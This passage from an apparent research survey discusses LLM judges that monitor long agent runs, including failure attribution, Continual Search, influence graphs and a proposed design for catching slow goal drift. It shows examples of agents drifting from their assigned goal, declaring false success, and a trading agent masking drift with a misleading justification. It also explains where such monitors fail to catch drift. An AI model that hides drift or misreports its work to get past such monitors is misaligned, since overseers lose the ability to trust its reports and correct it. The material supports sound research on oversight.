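| Timeline without the names of clicked elements | 72.3 | 40.1 |
| Timeline without the descriptions of changes | 67.1 | 34.3 |

A judge given only the timeline sees a summary of the agent's history. Letting it ask about the original screenshots added 2.3 points when it judged whole runs and 7.0 points when it judged individual steps. This suggests that access to the raw record matters more for rating steps than for judging success, which is encouraging for adherence ratings.

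Even the best version missed 57% of the faulty steps, and about half of the steps it flagged were correct. The labels also differ from adherence ratings. Annotators marked a step as faulty only if it harmed the final result or a later step used its wrong result, so an agent that strayed from its goal and came back could have every step labeled correct if the detour was harmless.

The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, likewise opens images one at a time so that it doesn't silently skip any. It can also open the agent's finished files and return to suspicious parts of the run.

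### Telling the judge to keep looking

A judge that can open any part of the record may still stop at the first plausible answer. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy called Continual Search in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*. Their judge gets the record of a failed run as files and has to find the root cause using search and reading tools.

The judge first answers the usual prompt, then gets three more turns in the same conversation. In the second turn, it is told that its answer is untested and to work it out again from the start. In the third and fourth, it is given a list of the files it hasn't opened and told to open them all. From the third turn on, it may change its answer only to an earlier cause, and only if it can quote the evidence. If the record is a single file, the judge is instead told to recheck its candidates or reread the parts it covered least. In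 the control condition, the judge starts from the same first answer and is told only to reconsider it, three times.

The experiment used five datasets. Raj and colleagues compiled MegaRCA-Mix, whose records include configuration files and system logs as well as the agent's steps. TRAIL contains runs by coding and question-answering agents. TELBench contains web-research runs like those in which Wang, Feng and colleagues looked for the first faulty segment. The customer-service runs come from *AgentRx* (2026), a system for diagnosing failures. Who&When has the shortest runs, which were produced by automatically assembled teams. Each dataset has its own accuracy score, so the rows aren't comparable.

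| Dataset | Runs | Median tokens | Opus 4.8, first answer | Opus 4.8, told to reconsider | Opus 4.8, Continual Search | GPT-5.5, first answer | GPT-5.5, Continual Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 50 | 286,000 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 | 0.356 | 0.569 |
| TRAIL | 148 | 100,000 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 | 0.429 | 0.494 |
| TELBench | 33 | 39,000 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
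| AgentRx | 29 | 7,200 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.310 | 0.241 |
| Who&When | 126 | 2,400 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 | 0.516 | 0.437 |

Continual Search helped on the three datasets with long records. The TELBench gain was two more correct runs for each model. The TRAIL result is better supported, because in all four repetitions Opus 4.8 did better with Continual Search than when it was only told to reconsider. On MegaRCA-Mix, GPT-5.5 also reached 0.569 when it was only told to reconsider, so its improvement there didn't depend on the instruction to open more files.

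Opus 4.8 apparently missed decisive evidence when it read less. On MegaRCA-Mix, it had looked at 70.5% of the available kinds of evidence when it gave its first answer. Continual Search raised this to 98.5%, while telling the judge to reconsider raised it only to 75.6%. In one case, the judge blamed an agent for giving up after waiting three seconds for an email. It then opened the configuration file and the console log, and found that the agent had waited the full three minutes in simulated time. The environment had failed to send the reply.

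Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains. Taking the majority of four independent answers from Opus 4.8 on TRAIL lowered the score to 0.430 and cost $6.52 per run, compared with $3.43 for Continual Search.

On the short records, the judge had usually read nearly everything before its first answer. Raj and colleagues think the later turns then pressured it to change that answer. On the Who&When runs, GPT-5.5's correct answers fell from 65 to 55. A designer of adherence ratings should therefore be careful about prompting the judge again early in a run, when little history is left to search.

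Long records remain a problem for judges that use Continual Search. When Raj and colleagues divided each of the three long datasets into thirds by log size, Opus 4.8 did worse on larger logs both before and after the extra turns. In the largest third of MegaRCA-Mix and of TELBench, the extra turns brought no gain. These groups have only 11 to 17 runs, and the gain persisted in the largest third of TRAIL, so it is unclear at what size the method stops working. But the logs in the largest third of MegaRCA-Mix have a median size of 3.4 megabytes, or very roughly 900,000 tokens, and a judge that opens every file of such a record faces the same problems as one that reads the full history.

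### Links that lead back to the log

A list of unopened files shows the judge what it hasn't read, but not which parts belong together. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a graph of the run. A builder agent reads the log and groups its steps into nodes, each with the original step numbers and a short description of what the agents received and produced. The builder then links two nodes if the later one reused something from the earlier one in a way that contributed to the failure. A critic checks the graph against the log for up to three rounds.

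A second agent, the reader, starts from a suspicious node and follows the links backwards. It may shift blame to an earlier node only if the original log confirms what the link describes. When Sonnet 4 was the reader, it opened several original steps in 86.5% of runs and relied on the graph alone in 1.6%.

In one of their examples, an agent team lost track of its goal. The user had asked about sending a DVD to Colombia, but the first step recast the task as fixing an "unknown language" error message, and the following steps worked on that error. At the end, an agent confirmed that the error was gone and declared success without returning to the DVD. The graph links the first step directly to the final check, so a judge rating the last step can see where its goal came from. A window of three steps would show only competent debugging, although a judge with the original question in its prompt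 should still notice that something is wrong.

The table shows how often three models named the decisive step in the short Who&When runs.

| What the model received | Opus 5 | Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 46.4% | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| Log with consecutive steps by one agent grouped together | 48.8% | 48.4% | 45.2% |
| Graph with one node for each of those groups | 52.0% | 49.6% | 51.2% |
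| Adaptive graph, with original steps on request | 55.2% | 54.0% | 53.2% |

For the two weaker models, most of the improvement came from grouping the steps without changing their content. The models' accuracy in naming the responsible agent barely changed, so the grouping seems to have helped them pinpoint the step rather than understand the failure.

In a further test, Opus 5 found the decisive step in 50.4% of cases when it received the adaptive graph and the whole log in a single request, and in 55.2% when it could move around the graph and open steps as needed. The difference is six runs out of 125, so it could be chance, but it suggests that reading selectively at least does no harm.

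These runs have at most ten steps, and any current judge could read them whole. On the 58 longer runs, Opus 5 found the decisive step in 17 cases with the graph, 15 when it read the log step by step and 13 when it read everything at once. Using the graph also takes more tokens than reading the log, because the builder has to go through the run first. The graph makes sense for an important audit, but using it to rate every step of every run would take a lot of tokens.

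### From hundreds of requests to one

*OSWorld-Pro* takes the opposite approach. Its judge labels each step with the subgoals that the step targets and advances. The runs average 55 steps and 9 subgoals, and the longest has 149 steps.

Their first design sent a separate request for every combination of step and subgoal, or about 500 requests for an average run, not counting follow-up questions. Each request contained only one step's screenshot, reasoning and action, so the judge couldn't use the fact that the agent had to complete the subgoals in order.

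The second design used one request per step and added a very compact history, a list of the subgoals that the judge had assigned to all earlier steps. This design cut the number of requests to about 55, but the judge had to process them one after another, and a wrong label could mislead it about later steps.

The developers noticed that the judge kept reusing information from earlier requests, so in the final design they put the whole run into a single request. The paper attributes the design changes to speed, the number of requests and the reuse of information. It doesn't report how accurate the first two designs were, so the final choice isn't evidence that judges do better when they see the whole run.

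In the final design, a judge with the full history still fell well short of human annotators at judging progress. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 97.0 at identifying the subgoal that a step targeted, close to the humans' 98.4. On whether the step made progress, the label closest to adherence, it scored 74.7 and the humans 94.1. The paper suggests that progress is partly subjective, for instance when a change to a program adds a feature but also a bug.

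### A combined design for adherence

A designer could combine the useful parts of these systems fairly simply. For each step, the judge would receive the assigned goal, every message from the user, the last few steps word for word, and a running table of quantities that bear on the goal. It could also open any earlier step by number. In the notation for the three setups,

h_t = (U_t, Q_t, x_{t−k+1}, …, x_{t−1})

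where U_t contains the user's messages so far and Q_t is the table. The original steps x_1 to x_{t−1} stay in storage.

In the invented trading run, software can calculate the table from the trade records. The version below assumes the agent never sells shares in polluting companies.

| Step | Low-emission share of purchases | Low-emission share of all purchases so far | Polluting shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|
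| 1 | 95% | 95% | None |
| 10 | 77% | 86% | None |
| 20 | 57% | 76% | None |
| 30 | 37% | 66% | None |
| 40 | 17% | 56% | None |

At step 40, the table shows the whole decline, while a five-step window alone would show only the end of it. The last column also shows that the agent sold none of those shares, though an agent with a mandate to cut emissions should have sold some. The software adds rows without rewriting old ones, so it keeps the figures from step 1, which a running summary would gradually lose. It also takes the figures from the trades themselves, so the agent's claim that it was "balancing the portfolio" can't change them.

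If the figure for step 1 seems doubtful, the judge can open that step to check it. It can also open step 22 if the agent says the client approved a change there, although the client's messages should already be in view.

At step 40, the judge would read about 23,000 tokens instead of the full history's 120,000: 15,000 for the last five steps, perhaps 2,000 for the goal, messages and table, and 6,000 for opening two old steps. Over all 40 ratings, the total is at most about 890,000 tokens instead of 2.5 million, not counting any text the system has to resend after the judge opens a step. If software couldn't extract the figures from each step, a model would have to read the run once more to do it, adding another 120,000 tokens.

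Researchers have tested most of the parts on related tasks, but not the combination.

| Part | Closest test | Task in that test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and user's wishes always in view | VitaBench's checklist, which greatly helped a windowed judge | Task success |
| Last few steps word for word | StepShield, where a short window did about as well as all earlier steps | Finding rogue actions |
| Running table | No direct test with a judge of adherence | – |
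| Access to the original record | SeekJudge, Continual Search and Adaptive Influence Graphs | Task success and error location |
| All of these together | None | – |

The scoring method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* already uses fixed rules to decide what to keep. When a run exceeds 8,192 tokens, the method drops the oldest steps first but always keeps the task description and the step it is scoring.

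Several other methods resemble the running table. *StainFlow* (2026), which rates the steps of agents that operate a screen, tracks the state of the things a task involves and retrieves distant steps where that state changed. AgentRx gives its judge the full run and a log of violated constraints, with the step number and evidence for each. The judge may overrule an entry if the context justifies the action. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), explicitly tracking the current state helped agents answer questions about past conversations. Letting one model reason for longer did not help. It answered 76% of 50 questions correctly instead of 84%, a difference that could be due to chance.

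A table helps only if the judge compares it with the action. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) studies models that keep a ledger of constraints while solving a problem over several turns. The ledger can be consistent while the model's answer violates it, and a program that checks only the ledger will miss the violation. The judge should therefore be prompted to compare the current action with the first rows of the table and with the goal.

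### When the judge has no reason to look

The combined design still depends on someone suspecting the right thing. For a departure that the judge can recognize only by comparing early and late steps,

chance of catching it = chance of opening the early steps × chance of recognizing it once they are open

If a departure can be detected only from the early steps, a judge that opens those steps 20% of the time and recognizes 90% of such departures when it does will catch 18% of them. Making the record easier to access doesn't prompt the judge to open those steps.

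Slow drift provides few such reasons, because every step resembles the one before. SeekJudge stops asking questions when its timeline seems to contain enough evidence, and a timeline of 40 ordinary trading quarters might well seem enough. In the experiments on Continual Search and Adaptive Influence Graphs, the runs had failed, so there was always something to find. Even then, Opus 4.8 had opened the agent's own steps in only 38 of the 50 MegaRCA-Mix cases by the second turn. More information can also make a judge search less. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026), a judge inspected computer environments for harm that agents had caused. When it also had the record of the agent's actions, it made about half as many tool calls and missed more harm.

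An obvious precaution is to require the judge to open an early step at regular intervals, say every ten steps, and compare it with the latest one, even if nothing seems wrong. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a check at the end of a task may reveal a deviation only after the agent has spent a lot of effort on it, which is a good reason to check during the run. Mohammadi's judge caught more faults when told to check every step, which suggests that such instructions work.

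But a judge told to keep looking for problems may find them where there are none, as GPT-5.5's changed answers on short logs suggest. A designer should test the instruction on runs in which the agent sticks to its goal and count the false alarms.

The table can also miss changes, because it contains only the quantities somebody thought to include. Suppose the trading agent kept its low-emission share at 95% but gradually moved the money into a few very risky companies. Every row of the table would look excellent. The compulsory comparison might reveal the change if the judge read the original purchases as well as the figures. Showing the judge a few randomly chosen early steps, without telling it what to compare, could let it notice a change nobody had anticipated, but no published test shows how often it would.
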